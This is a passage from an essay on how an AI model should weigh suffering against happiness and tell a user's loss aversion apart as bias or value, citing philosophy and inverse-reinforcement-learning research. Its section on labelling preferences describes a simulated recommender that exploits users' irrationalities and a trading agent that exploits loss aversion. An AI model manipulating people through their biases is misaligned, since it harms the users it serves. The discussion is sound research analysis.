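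People asked for a percentage may name one that feels safely positive, even though the original question defined a positive world as one that is better to have than not, which in theory leaves no room for a wide middle range. Until someone runs the reversed question, the survey is weak evidence for a w above 1. Both sides have used it anyway. MacAskill emphasised the symmetrical judgements about adding people, while *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* discusses the study under the heading of popular support for asymmetries.

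People ask for far more happiness to offset suffering when they would have to cause the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot by Rozin and Royzman in which 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it. When they were asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, the lowest answer was 800. When the pleasure instead went to many people for a minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. If these answers measured w, it would be at least 800. But most of that figure probably reflects a reluctance to hurt one person for another's enjoyment, and someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally (w = 1) could be just as reluctant.

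### Whether symmetry is the default

Many people start from a w of 1 and ask anyone who disagrees to justify a different value. One reason is that pleasure seems to change gradually into pain. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen gives the example of eating bread, where the first four slices are pleasant, the next two are neutral and anything past the seventh is painful. This is a good reason to put pleasure and pain on one scale, but it doesn't show that both halves of the scale matter equally. Temperature is also a continuous scale, for example, yet ten degrees below freezing can harm a plant more than ten degrees above helps it.

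More than a century ago, the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that ethics would be simpler if pain were exactly as bad as pleasure is good, but that we have no reason to think the universe is arranged that way. Mathison agrees and concludes that symmetry needs defending as much as any other view. This seems right, although symmetry has the practical advantage of giving designers a specific value, w = 1, and they have to choose one. Most arguments against symmetry show at most that w is above 1.

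The Center for Reducing Suffering gives a counterexample in its *Reply to Gustafsson*. If a tiny pleasure counts as much as an equally tiny pain, and amounts add up, then enough tiny pleasures can outweigh torture. Many people find that unacceptable, but raising w, the weight given to suffering, only increases the number of pleasures needed. If a billion outweigh the torture when w is 1, ten billion will do so when w is 10. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject simple addition or hold that some suffering can't be outweighed by any amount of pleasure.

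Tomasik shows that someone can accept that pain and pleasure are symmetric as experiences and still deny that they are symmetric in how much they matter. He finds that much of what pain does in a mind is the opposite of what pleasure does. Pain makes an animal less likely to repeat an action and produces thoughts about how to stop it, while pleasure makes repetition more likely and produces thoughts about how to prolong it. Stress hormones have no clear opposite, but he doubts that they account for much of what makes suffering bad. He therefore thinks that some possible mind could feel a pleasure as strong as the pain of torture.

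Tomasik then imagines a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the bliss as strong as the torture. It seems obvious to him that nobody should press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree. But pressing a button is an action, so this case has the same weakness as Rozin and Royzman's. Tomasik recognises that some people might judge differently if the three minds already existed and the button would make them vanish.

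### The case for a heavier weight

The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld gives a gentler example, a drug with no drawbacks that gives people a joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. Mayerfeld thinks providing this drug would clearly matter less than providing anaesthesia. Most readers will probably agree, but their agreement might not show that w is above 1. A joy as intense as the pain of surgery without anaesthetic is very hard to imagine, so people may picture something milder. Woodard adds that questions about what to provide or prevent mix up the value of an outcome with our duties to bring it about.

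Woodard suggests comparing outcomes that nobody causes. Imagine two pairs of worlds in which Smith is the only inhabitant. He is at −10 and −1 in the first pair, and at 1 and 10 in the second. The question is whether the first gap is bigger than the second. The numbers have to stand for amounts of pain and pleasure, because if they stood for how good Smith's life is for him, the gaps would be equal by definition. Put this way, the example loses most of its intuitive force, and Woodard doesn't claim to know the answer. Mathison defends giving pain more weight, arguing that it lowers someone's well-being more than an equally intense pleasure raises it.

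If suffering gets extra weight, that weight could be constant or could grow. With a constant weight, each unit of suffering might count twice as much as a unit of happiness, so the weight changes abruptly at zero, the point where an experience is neither good nor bad. Woodard finds it puzzling that so much should depend on that one point. It also causes a practical problem, because designers have trouble locating zero, and a small mistake there would double or halve an experience's weight. Mayerfeld prefers a weight that rises with the depth of suffering. A small mistake about zero then makes only a small difference, because the first unit of suffering might count 1.2 times as much as a unit of happiness, and the tenth 3 times as much.

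Mayerfeld's view resembles prioritarianism, the idea that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The two differ about a toothache in an otherwise wonderful life. On Mayerfeld's view, the pain has priority because it is suffering, while under prioritarianism its priority usually depends on how the person's life is going overall.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to both kinds of weight. Suppose someone is hungry but wants to see the end of a film. Staying adds 3 units to her welfare and the hunger takes away 2, so she is better off by 1. If w is 2, the hunger counts as 4, so staying is morally worse by 1. Ord finds it absurd that staying could be morally worse when it is better for the only person affected. He also notes that with more people in the example, a change could be better for every one of them and still count as worse.

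Woodard calls this a powerful objection but not a decisive one, because some other principles that people take seriously, such as respect for certain liberties, can also conflict with what is better for everyone. The objection applies only to a weight added at the moral stage, after we know how good or bad things are for her. If hunger is instead twice as bad *for her* as an equally intense pleasure is good, the 2 units already include the extra weight, and what is better for her is never morally worse. A designer drawn to a high w therefore has a good reason to build it into the measure of welfare, but must then explain why people so often accept trades that this weight makes bad for them.

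An assistant could also put suffering first without a w above 1. The philosophers R. N. Smart and J. J. C. Smart both suggested that people agree more about what is bad than about what is good. Two people may argue about whether poetry is better than a parlour game, but both would rather visit the dentist occasionally than have toothache all the time. If the Smarts are right, an assistant spending money on a stranger it knows nothing about should probably pay for the dentist rather than a concert, because the stranger may not like concerts. Woodard notes that the writers who make this suggestion give no evidence for it, and that people may be less aware of their bad feelings than of their good ones. The suggestion could be tested, though, and it would no longer be a reason to put suffering first once the assistant got to know the person.

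### Explanations from how pain works

Some philosophers try to explain the asymmetry by the effects of pain. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, argues that suffering always comes with a desire for it to stop, while pleasure and desire can each occur without the other. In one study he cites, people chose solutions containing small doses of morphine over salt water although they reported no extra pleasure. Rats given amphetamines pressed a lever frantically for sugar without seeming to enjoy it more than usual. Other rats, with damage to their motivational system, still made the facial expressions of pleasure when they tasted sugar but no longer tried to get it.

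Pain looks different, because some patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, say that they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them. Rats with similar damage stop avoiding places where they get hurt. Shriver infers that the unpleasantness of pain and the wish to avoid it go together. Corns disagrees, arguing that a pain's unpleasantness and its motivating force can occur separately. Shriver accepts that later findings could undermine his claim.

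Even if Shriver is right about the brain, that is far from enough to set a value for w. Pleasure's looser connection to desire suggests that its value varies with how much people want it, not that it is always low. On this view, an intense pleasure that someone badly wants could count for as much as an equally intense pain. Yet he ends by suggesting that no number of trivial pleasures could justify causing intense suffering, a much stronger conclusion than his evidence supports.

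He also relies on ratios from psychology that don't measure w. In one study, people recorded their feelings for 56 days while independent raters judged how good or bad each day's events would be for an average person. On days when the good and bad events were about equal, people reported more bad feeling than good. Two researchers later estimated from such findings that bad is 3.14 times as strong as good. But this ratio compares how strongly bad and good events affect people's feelings, which a system with a w of 1 already takes into account. Another of his figures, a ratio of 2.9 good feelings to each bad one as the threshold for flourishing, came from a mathematical model that critics showed in 2013 to be invalid.

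Pallies, in *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* (2025), offers a different explanation. Pain motivates us to pursue a goal but also distracts us from pursuing it. A toothache gives someone a strong reason to ring the dentist and makes it harder to concentrate on the call. Pallies argues that pains, and some pleasures, therefore do short-term harm beyond how they feel, and that almost any system for alerting us to problems and getting us to solve them will have this drawback.

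This would explain much of the intuition without making a unit of suffering count for more in itself. Suppose an afternoon of toothache is worth −5 as a feeling and also spoils work and conversation worth another 3, while an equally intense pleasure that interferes with nothing is worth +5. The toothache then seems to matter 1.6 times as much as the pleasure. But if a designer set w at 1.6 for this reason, an assistant that also kept track of the spoiled work and conversation would count that loss twice and arrive at −11 instead of −8.

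### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Everything so far assumes that enough happiness could make up for any amount of suffering. Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas makes many readers doubt this. The city is a paradise, but its happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks readers mainly object to the way the city treats the child. He imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country, and that rescuing her would happen to destroy a city that played no part in her suffering. In that case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her to suffer.

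However, Mogensen sets out an argument that some lives are so bad that no number of good lives could make up for adding even one of these terrible lives. The argument has two main premises.

- Take any group of wonderful lives. If enough lives that fall just short of being worth living come with them, adding the whole lot makes the world worse.
- There is some number of lives of torture, perhaps ten billion, that is worse than *any* number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.

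He also assumes that we can always compare two populations, that if population A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, and that people unaffected by a change make no difference to whether it is an improvement.

The argument first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than some number, k, of slightly bad lives. We could then replace each of ten billion tortured lives with k slightly bad ones, so ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times k slightly bad lives. That contradicts the second premise.

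By the first premise, adding any group of wonderful lives along with enough slightly bad lives makes the world worse. Replacing all those slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes it worse still. So adding the wonderful lives and one tortured life makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives there are.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject an assumption. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, since it seems to favour ending all life. Rejecting the assumption that unaffected people don't matter would mean that facts about ancient Egyptians could bear on whether to have children today. Allowing that some populations can't be compared is easier to accept but doesn't help much, because the argument still works with ten billion tortured lives in place of one. The remaining option is to reject one of the two premises.

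A designer who adds up welfare with a fixed w has already rejected the second premise. If a tortured life is at −1,000 and a slightly bad one is at −1, then more than ten trillion slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. The value of w makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides. Some people find this harder to believe than Mogensen's conclusion. They could instead reject the first premise and hold that a few lives are so rich in what matters most, such as autonomy or meaning, that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. About 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, and if their lives fall just short of being worth living, this premise may determine whether the best human lives can outweigh them.

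Anyone who thinks that some suffering is beyond compensation also has to say where such suffering begins. Tomasik suggests that it begins when the sufferer would no longer consent to continue for the sake of a later reward. He sees problems with this test, since someone who gets nothing in return for a pinprick has no reason to consent to it, and a person in extreme bliss might consent to anything, which would seem to justify the opposite rule just as well.

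Wherever the line falls, it creates a jump in value. *Lopsided Lives* (Pummer, 2017) examines a similar jump while asking whether anything besides pleasure is good for us in itself. Suppose, as seems plausible, that a life with no pleasure and enough pain can't be better than some limit, however much knowledge or friendship it contains. Two lives without pleasure could then differ by only a little pain and still fall on opposite sides of the line. If we give both the same enormous amount of knowledge and friendship, the one with less pain becomes enormously good and the other does not. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in pain could matter that much.

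The same problem arises if pleasure can make up for pain just below a line but not for pain just above it. Consent may give the line a natural place, but it doesn't make the jump any smaller. Pummer argues that the simplest solution to his own puzzle is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Hedonism doesn't require a w above 1, because a life of constant pain without pleasure scores badly even when the two count equally.

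### Which views apply to other minds

If suffering itself warrants extra weight, that weight should apply to anything that can suffer, but if the weight comes from a side effect of suffering, it should apply only where the side effect occurs. Pummer thinks there could be beings able to give much of their attention to other things however much pain they are in. If Pallies is right, pain would do such beings less extra harm than it does us. A designer who had raised w because pain distracts us should then lower it for them, whereas Mayerfeld would keep the extra weight.

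Vinding suggests that complete contentment may be the best possible state, which would make the asymmetry basic in a more radical way. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes Epicurean and Buddhist views of this kind, in which intense pleasure adds no value to a state free of pain, fear and boredom. No finite weight w can therefore describe these views.

| Position | Where the priority comes from | Would it hold for a mind built differently? |
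|---|---|---|
| Mayerfeld; Mathison | Suffering counts for more in itself | Yes |
| Epicurean and Buddhist views | Pleasure adds nothing to contentment | Yes |
| The argument that Mogensen sets out | General principles for comparing populations | Yes |
| Shriver | Suffering always brings a desire for it to end, and pleasure has no such fixed tie | Only if its pleasures and desires also come apart |
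| Pallies | Pain distracts us from the ends it makes us pursue | Only if its pain distracts it in the same way |
| R. N. Smart and J. J. C. Smart | People agree more about what is bad | Only if others can recognise what is bad for it more easily than what is good |

The views in the last three rows have the advantage that evidence could confirm or refute them. A designer can also often deal directly with what they describe, by counting the distraction or finding out what a person enjoys. The views in the first three rows would justify giving suffering a fixed weight, or absolute priority, for every mind. But they rest mostly on judgements about imagined cases, and people's answers change with the wording and whether they have to press the button themselves.

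## Telling a bias from a value when learning from choices

Suppose the user's answers to several coin tosses show that she gives each dollar lost 1.5 times the weight of each dollar won. The toss that wins $6 or loses $5 then scores

½ × 6 − ½ × 1.5 × 5 = 3 − 3.75 = −0.75,

so she refuses it. When the same offer arrives while she is busy, the assistant has to know where the 1.5 comes from.

If her choice reflects a bias, a dollar lost is exactly as bad for her as a dollar won is good, but she overweights losses when she chooses. Refusing the toss then costs her 50 cents on average, and the assistant should take it. If her choice reflects a value, losing a dollar is 1.5 times as bad for her as winning one is good. Taking the toss would then leave her worse off on average by the equivalent of 75 cents, and the assistant should refuse.

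Watching her answer more offers like this won't help, because both readings multiply every loss by 1.5 before she chooses and so predict the same answers. Readings in between fit too. A loss might really be 1.2 times as bad for her, with a bias in her choices adding a further factor of 1.25, and the product would still be 1.5. In that case the toss is worth nothing to her, because 3 − ½ × 1.2 × 5 = 0. The assistant should therefore take the toss if the true weight on losses is below 1.2 and refuse it if the weight is higher, but her choices reveal only the product of the two factors.

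### Why behaviour can't settle it

The problem goes well beyond loss aversion, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of her reasoning, including her mistakes. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows it perfectly. Their theorem is that

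for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. This planner fits any reward function, so the user might want to lose as much money as possible but choose actions that don't achieve it.

The natural response is that such a planner is absurd and that we should prefer simpler explanations. Researchers often escape similar impossibility results this way. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

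- She wants nothing, and her planner is a fixed set of habits.
- She wants, at every moment, to do precisely what she does, and she always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite of whatever she does, and she always fails.

Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, so no full explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each of these absurd explanations is the policy plus a few lines of code, so none is much longer than the shortest possible explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so for any sensible account of what she wants, there is another about as simple on which she wants the opposite.

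Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. They make what seems a mild assumption, that basic operations such as reversing a sign are short in the language used. The coin toss doesn't need the conjecture, because the bias reading and the value reading have the same parts. The 1.5 is in the planner in the bias reading and in the reward function in the value reading, so simplicity gives hardly any reason to choose between them.

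A system also cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how much worse a system does than the best course of action. Whatever the system does, at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

Observing people in a wider range of situations helps only if they choose well. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied experts who pursue the same reward in different environments. Two such experts can be enough to reveal the reward, apart from a constant that can't be recovered from behaviour. They are enough exactly when a matrix built from the environments' transition probabilities has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. This condition always fails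 if the environment includes something that changes independently of everything else, including the experts' actions, such as stock market fluctuations. Rolland and colleagues also assume that the experts act optimally apart from some deliberate randomness. If the user overweights losses in every environment, observing her in new ones will keep producing choices that fit both a bias and a value.

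### Assumptions that make inference possible

To get further, a designer has to add claims about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Nobody could derive these claims from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and compare the problem to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly make such assumptions when they judge each other, and they must share many of them, since their judgements often agree.

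*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why designers should get these assumptions right. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several long nights. A system that attributed this behavior to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student could write it again.

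Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough, because someone who always maximises a reward looks the same as someone who always minimises its negative. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the system already has her reward function for some of the tasks.

A system that assumes the user chooses almost optimally will lean towards treating her loss aversion as a value rather than a bias, because only the value reading makes her choices fully optimal. A designer who adopted the assumption only to rule out absurd explanations could therefore favour the value reading by accident.

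Knowing what she wants in some tasks is more useful here. Suppose the user plays a betting game for charity and cares only about the total raised, so a loss is no worse than an equal gain is good. If she still refuses favourable tosses, the system can learn that her choices overweight losses. It could then interpret her refusals with her own money the same way. This works only if the bias is the same in both settings, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

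Shah and colleagues tested the approach on simulated people who moved around a grid of rewards and penalties. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and others could see only a few steps ahead. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned, then adjusted the reward function until the network reproduced their behaviour. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning the planner, even when the system was given some of the rewards. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine data with what researchers already know about human biases.

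Examining how someone reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She might want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but seeing which calculation she made would distinguish them. The observer would still have to know what each step in her thinking stood for.

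Charpentier and colleagues measured people's feelings separately from their choices and found that losses weighed more than gains only in the choices. This is evidence that loss aversion is a bias rather than a value if we assume that feelings show how good or bad an outcome is for someone, which is a normative assumption.

### Building a known bias into the choice model

A designer can also specify a bias in advance and have the system estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for temptation and false beliefs. Its model multiplies the value of something d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the person is. People who discount the future like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the 30th day arrives.

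In one test, a simulated person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A model that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues instead slightly favoured the cafe, with a 59% probability that she preferred it, because someone who prefers the cafe may still give in when she passes the doughnut shop. The model can also account for false beliefs. For example, someone who walks towards a closed noodle shop may want noodles and not know that it is closed. A false belief could also explain the user's choice about the coin toss, since the user may have suspected that the coin was rigged.

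Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar behaviour, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. So the model's inferences roughly match people's. However, the researchers had decided beforehand that giving in to temptation is a departure from what someone wants. The match shows that other people share this assumption, as would many smokers who want to quit. Economists have not agreed on whether loss aversion is also such a departure.

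Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built loss aversion into the choice model. They started with prospect theory's value function, which has one multiplier for gains, k₊, and another for losses, k₋. If gains and losses have the same exponent, k₋/k₊ is the loss-aversion coefficient, λ. The simulated person learns by trial and error, and the function applies to the difference between each outcome and what the person expected, so winning $6 after expecting $10 counts as a loss of $4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's behaviour matches the observed behaviour as closely as possible. They had to smooth the function slightly near the reference point, where its slope can otherwise become infinite and disrupt the calculation.

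They demonstrated the method on a grid world and on a model of how ride-sharing passengers respond to price changes, using a company's data on prices and travel times. They also showed that the part of the error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed choices in a given situation, so four times as many choices would halve it.

With enough data, the assistant could use this method to learn that the user's k₋/k₊ is about 1.5. That is enough to predict her behaviour or design incentives for her, which were Ratliff and Mazumdar's aims. But an assistant that acts for her also needs to know whether to maximise v, which includes the extra weight on losses, or the plain sum of money, and it can't learn this from the fitted model.

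### When the choice model is wrong

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) examined how much damage a wrong model of human choice does. They simulated people with known reward functions and eight kinds of irrationality, each changing one part of the standard calculation for planning ahead. In small random worlds, a robot watched up to 30 actions and tried to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had.

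The robot did very badly when it made the standard assumption that a biased person is rational apart from random noise. It could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. But when it had the right model of her bias, most kinds of irrationality, at least at some strengths, made her values easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's.

A driving simulation shows how this can happen. Each driver had one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so their behaviour supplied only about 0.3% of the information needed to identify those preferences. Drivers who planned three steps ahead supplied about half of that information, because those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake.

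Loss aversion was the only exception. Chan and colleagues modelled it by replacing a positive reward r with log(1 + r) and a negative one with −c log(1 + |r|), where c sets the strength of the aversion. In the random worlds, no value of c made a person more informative than a rational one. This may be because overweighting losses mostly makes people avoid the same things more strongly, whatever else they want. Even a perfect model of the user's loss aversion may therefore not give the assistant the advantage it would get from a perfect model of her impatience.

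Chan and colleagues also found that a robot that knew the type of bias often did better than one using the standard assumption, even when it was wrong about the bias's strength. But a mistake about strength can still lead to bad choices. Suppose the asymmetry is a bias and the user overweights losses by a factor of 1.5, but the assistant corrects her choices using the textbook figure of 2.25. It will infer that losing a dollar is only about 0.67 times (1.5/2.25) as bad for her as winning a dollar is good. It will then accept a coin toss that wins her $6 or loses her $8, for an average loss of $1.

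In these simulations, the researchers knew the right model because they had programmed the simulated people, but the right model of a real user is in dispute. If her loss aversion is a value rather than a bias, the standard model describes her correctly and a model that removes her loss aversion is wrong. The warning about wrong models therefore applies as much to designers who correct the asymmetry as to those who leave it alone.

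More recent work still depends on this kind of choice. For example, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) can correct for what people fail to notice only because it starts by defining their true reward.

### What to label as a preference

Even a correct model of someone's biases can be dangerous in a system that has its own goals. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that such a system should have as much information as possible about people's preferences and as little as possible about their irrationalities. A system with information only about a person's preferences has to influence her by offering something she wants, while one with information only about her irrationalities can influence her only by exploiting them.

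They illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Each video has five features that people may enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is its distance from her irrationalities, the probability that she finishes it is

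e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

The value she gets from watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², where zero is the value of whatever else she would have done with the time. The tricks affect whether she watches but add nothing to the value.

A system with complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos but left them worse off, with an average score of about −2.4. When a system always chose the video the user would most enjoy, users finished only about 46% of the videos but scored about +3. Among the systems built to maximise viewing, the one that started with information only about users' preferences did the least harm. It became more harmful as it learned users' irrationalities from what they watched, while the one that started with information only about irrationalities became less harmful as it learned their preferences.

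Some of this follows from the set-up. Preferences and irrationalities have exactly the same effect on viewing, but only preferences count towards the user's welfare, so a system that begins by exploiting irrationalities must serve her less well. The negative score also depends on the number 10. With 15 in its place, even the all-knowing system would have left users better off, though by less than the system that chose what they would enjoy. The simulation's most useful finding is that keeping information about biases from a system only delays the harm, because the system learns the biases anyway.

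Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, advises that AIs learn what is labelled as a preference and not what is labelled as a bias. The labels matter because a system that learns only from behaviour may mistake a bias for a preference and then work to satisfy it. Gorman and Armstrong want people to supply normative assumptions as labelled examples. Some labels would help resolve conflicts, for instance by ranking moral values above tastes. Others would describe how someone wants to be, such as free of unconscious fears. The user could mark which of a sample of her refusals she stands by and which she attributes to nerves.

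This advice seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that a system can learn more when it understands a person's biases. Which one applies depends on whose goals the system pursues. A trading agent that earned a fee on every trade could exploit its user's loss aversion by describing each trade as a way to avoid a loss. An assistant that acts for her needs to know about the same bias, or it will keep refusing tosses that she would be better off taking.

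### How welfare economists handle loss aversion

Economists who advise governments have the same problem, because they use people's choices to estimate what is good for those people. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed correcting the choices with a formula. The work concerned surveys that measure how good or bad it is to live in a given state of health, as Sugden (2022) explains in *Debiasing or regularisation?* A survey might ask what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be exactly as good as living with a certain illness. If the answer is 90%, the standard method scores life with the illness at 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

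The trouble is that asking the question in a different way tends to give a different score. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that people asked this question treat the illness as their reference point and so see death as a loss. If u is the true score and we leave aside how people weigh probabilities, someone with a loss-aversion coefficient of λ is indifferent when

p(1 − u) = λ(1 − p)u, so u = p / (p + λ(1 − p)).

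With p at 0.9 and λ at 1.5, u is about 0.86. The gap between the illness and full health is then about 0.14 instead of 0.10, so curing the illness counts for about 43% more. Bleichrodt and colleagues fit a model with loss aversion and probability weighting to people's answers, keep the resulting scores, and set λ to 1 when they recommend decisions. In their experiment, this removed the discrepancies between the two ways of asking.

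They justify setting λ to 1 by assuming that expected utility, in which people weigh outcomes only by their probabilities, is the right standard for decisions under uncertainty. They also limit the correction to cases where an outcome is a gain or a loss only because of how it is described. The assistant's user may fall outside that limit, because she really would have $5 less, whereas a survey respondent who imagines an illness loses nothing by answering. Anyone who wants to apply the correction to her needs to argue that her loss is bad only because of how she describes it.

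Sugden doubts that this kind of correction uncovers anyone's true preferences. Suppose you win a prize and can take €100 or an even chance of €250 or nothing. You can see both options as gains, or you can see yourself as already having €100 and risking it for another €150. If you don't otherwise mind risk but have a λ above 1.5, you would take the gamble in the first case and refuse it in the second. Sugden argues that neither view is the correct one. Expected utility theory requires your choices to be consistent, but it doesn't determine which of the inconsistent choices you should give up.

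His alternative is to describe the correction as regularisation. A public health service has to turn inconsistent answers into one set of scores, and it can do this openly, by its own standards, without claiming that the respondents made mistakes. Regularisation is also a more honest description of what an assistant's designer would be doing. But the designer would still need a way to choose the standard, and a user has more reason than a survey respondent to object to someone else's standard, because the assistant is spending her money.

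Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, put the two readings into one formula. Let x be the amount of some good a person chooses, y the money she has left for everything else, and r her reference point for x. Her choices maximise u(x) + y + v(x, r), where v is the part that depends on gains and losses. Her welfare is

u(x) + y + πv(x, r),

where π is 0 if reference dependence is a bias and 1 if it is a real preference. (It has nothing to do with the policy π in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.) Reck and Seibold don't try to estimate π. They treat it as a judgement that someone has to make, and ask which conclusions depend on it.

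Some policy choices don't depend on whether a behavior reflects a bias or a real preference. Many Germans retire exactly at the official retirement age, apparently because they use it as a reference point and see working longer as a loss of leisure. If this is a bias, they retire too early, and raising the official age moves them closer to the best age for them. If it is a real preference, raising the official age makes the leisure they have look better by comparison. In the simplest model, they gain either way. But the effect of giving larger pensions to people who retire later does depend on which it is. If early retirement is a mistake, a large bonus can correct it, while if it reflects a real preference, too large a bonus distorts people's decisions and lowers welfare.

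This suggests that an assistant should look for options that are good on both readings. The user might set aside a small betting fund and come to think of the money as already spent. If the fund holds $5, the toss leaves it with $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50, compared with $5 if she refuses. Since she no longer counts any of these outcomes as a loss, she should take the toss on either reading. The fund wouldn't help if putting the money in felt like a loss, or if she still minded every lost toss.

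The idea can also be taken too far. In Reck and Seibold's simplest model, a lower reference point is always better, so governments should raise the official retirement age as high as they can. Reck and Seibold resist this conclusion, partly because people may also have a reference point for consumption, which could reverse the result. The version they published in 2026 reports welfare gains only from local increases in the retirement age.

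### Evidence to collect besides the bets

A designer has to make normative assumptions, but can collect evidence that makes some more reasonable than others. The designer can ask four questions about a user whose choices weigh losses 1.5 times as heavily as equal gains.

- Does the weight survive reframing? The assistant could describe the same toss by its effect on her balance, so that $100 becomes $106 or $95. If she accepts this version and refuses the original, the wording produced at least some of the 1.5. That favours the bias reading unless the wording also changes how the result will feel to her.
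- Does it survive an explanation of the bias? The assistant could tell her that refusing these tosses costs her about 50 cents each time, and ask whether she wants it to keep refusing. Bleichrodt and colleagues would themselves prefer to have an interviewer ask people to reconsider inconsistent choices, and offer their formula as a "quick and dirty" substitute. But people can be talked into things. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one side. She should therefore hear the case for refusing as well, and the assistant should ask again on another day.
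- Does it survive repetition? If she takes more tosses once she has won and lost a few, her early refusals may have come from inexperience. The assistant should compare her answers to a single toss before and after, since a series of tosses is a different and safer bet.
- Does it match how the outcomes later felt? She could predict how she will feel about winning and losing, and then rate her feelings after each result. If losing $5 turns out to affect her about as much as winning $5, as it might given how badly Kermer and colleagues' students predicted their reactions to losing, the 1.5 didn't come from her feelings. If losing affects her 1.5 times as much, the value reading becomes much more likely. Feelings may not cover everything, however. She might have needed the $5 for her bus fare.

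Each of these tests relies on a different assumption: that descriptions shouldn't matter, that informed choices are better than uninformed ones, that experienced choices are better than inexperienced ones, or that feelings measure welfare. Someone who rejects an assumption can reject the result that depends on it, so a designer should record which assumption each conclusion depends on. If all four tests agree, rejecting their conclusion means rejecting several plausible assumptions.

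The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive for a bet this small. If q is the probability that the value reading is true, taking the toss is worth

0.50 × (1 − q) − 0.75 × q = 0.50 − 1.25q

to the user, measured in dollars won. That is positive as long as q is below 40%. An assistant that starts out undecided between the two readings should therefore refuse the toss, and a modest amount of evidence for the bias reading would be enough to change its decision.

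## Choosing the weight: copy it, correct it or count it as welfare

Suppose the designers have measured the user's λ at 1.5 but still don't know whether it reflects a bias or a value. They can copy it, correct it or count it as welfare. Each option puts the 1.5 in a different part of the system and can fail differently.

### Copying the user's attitude to risk

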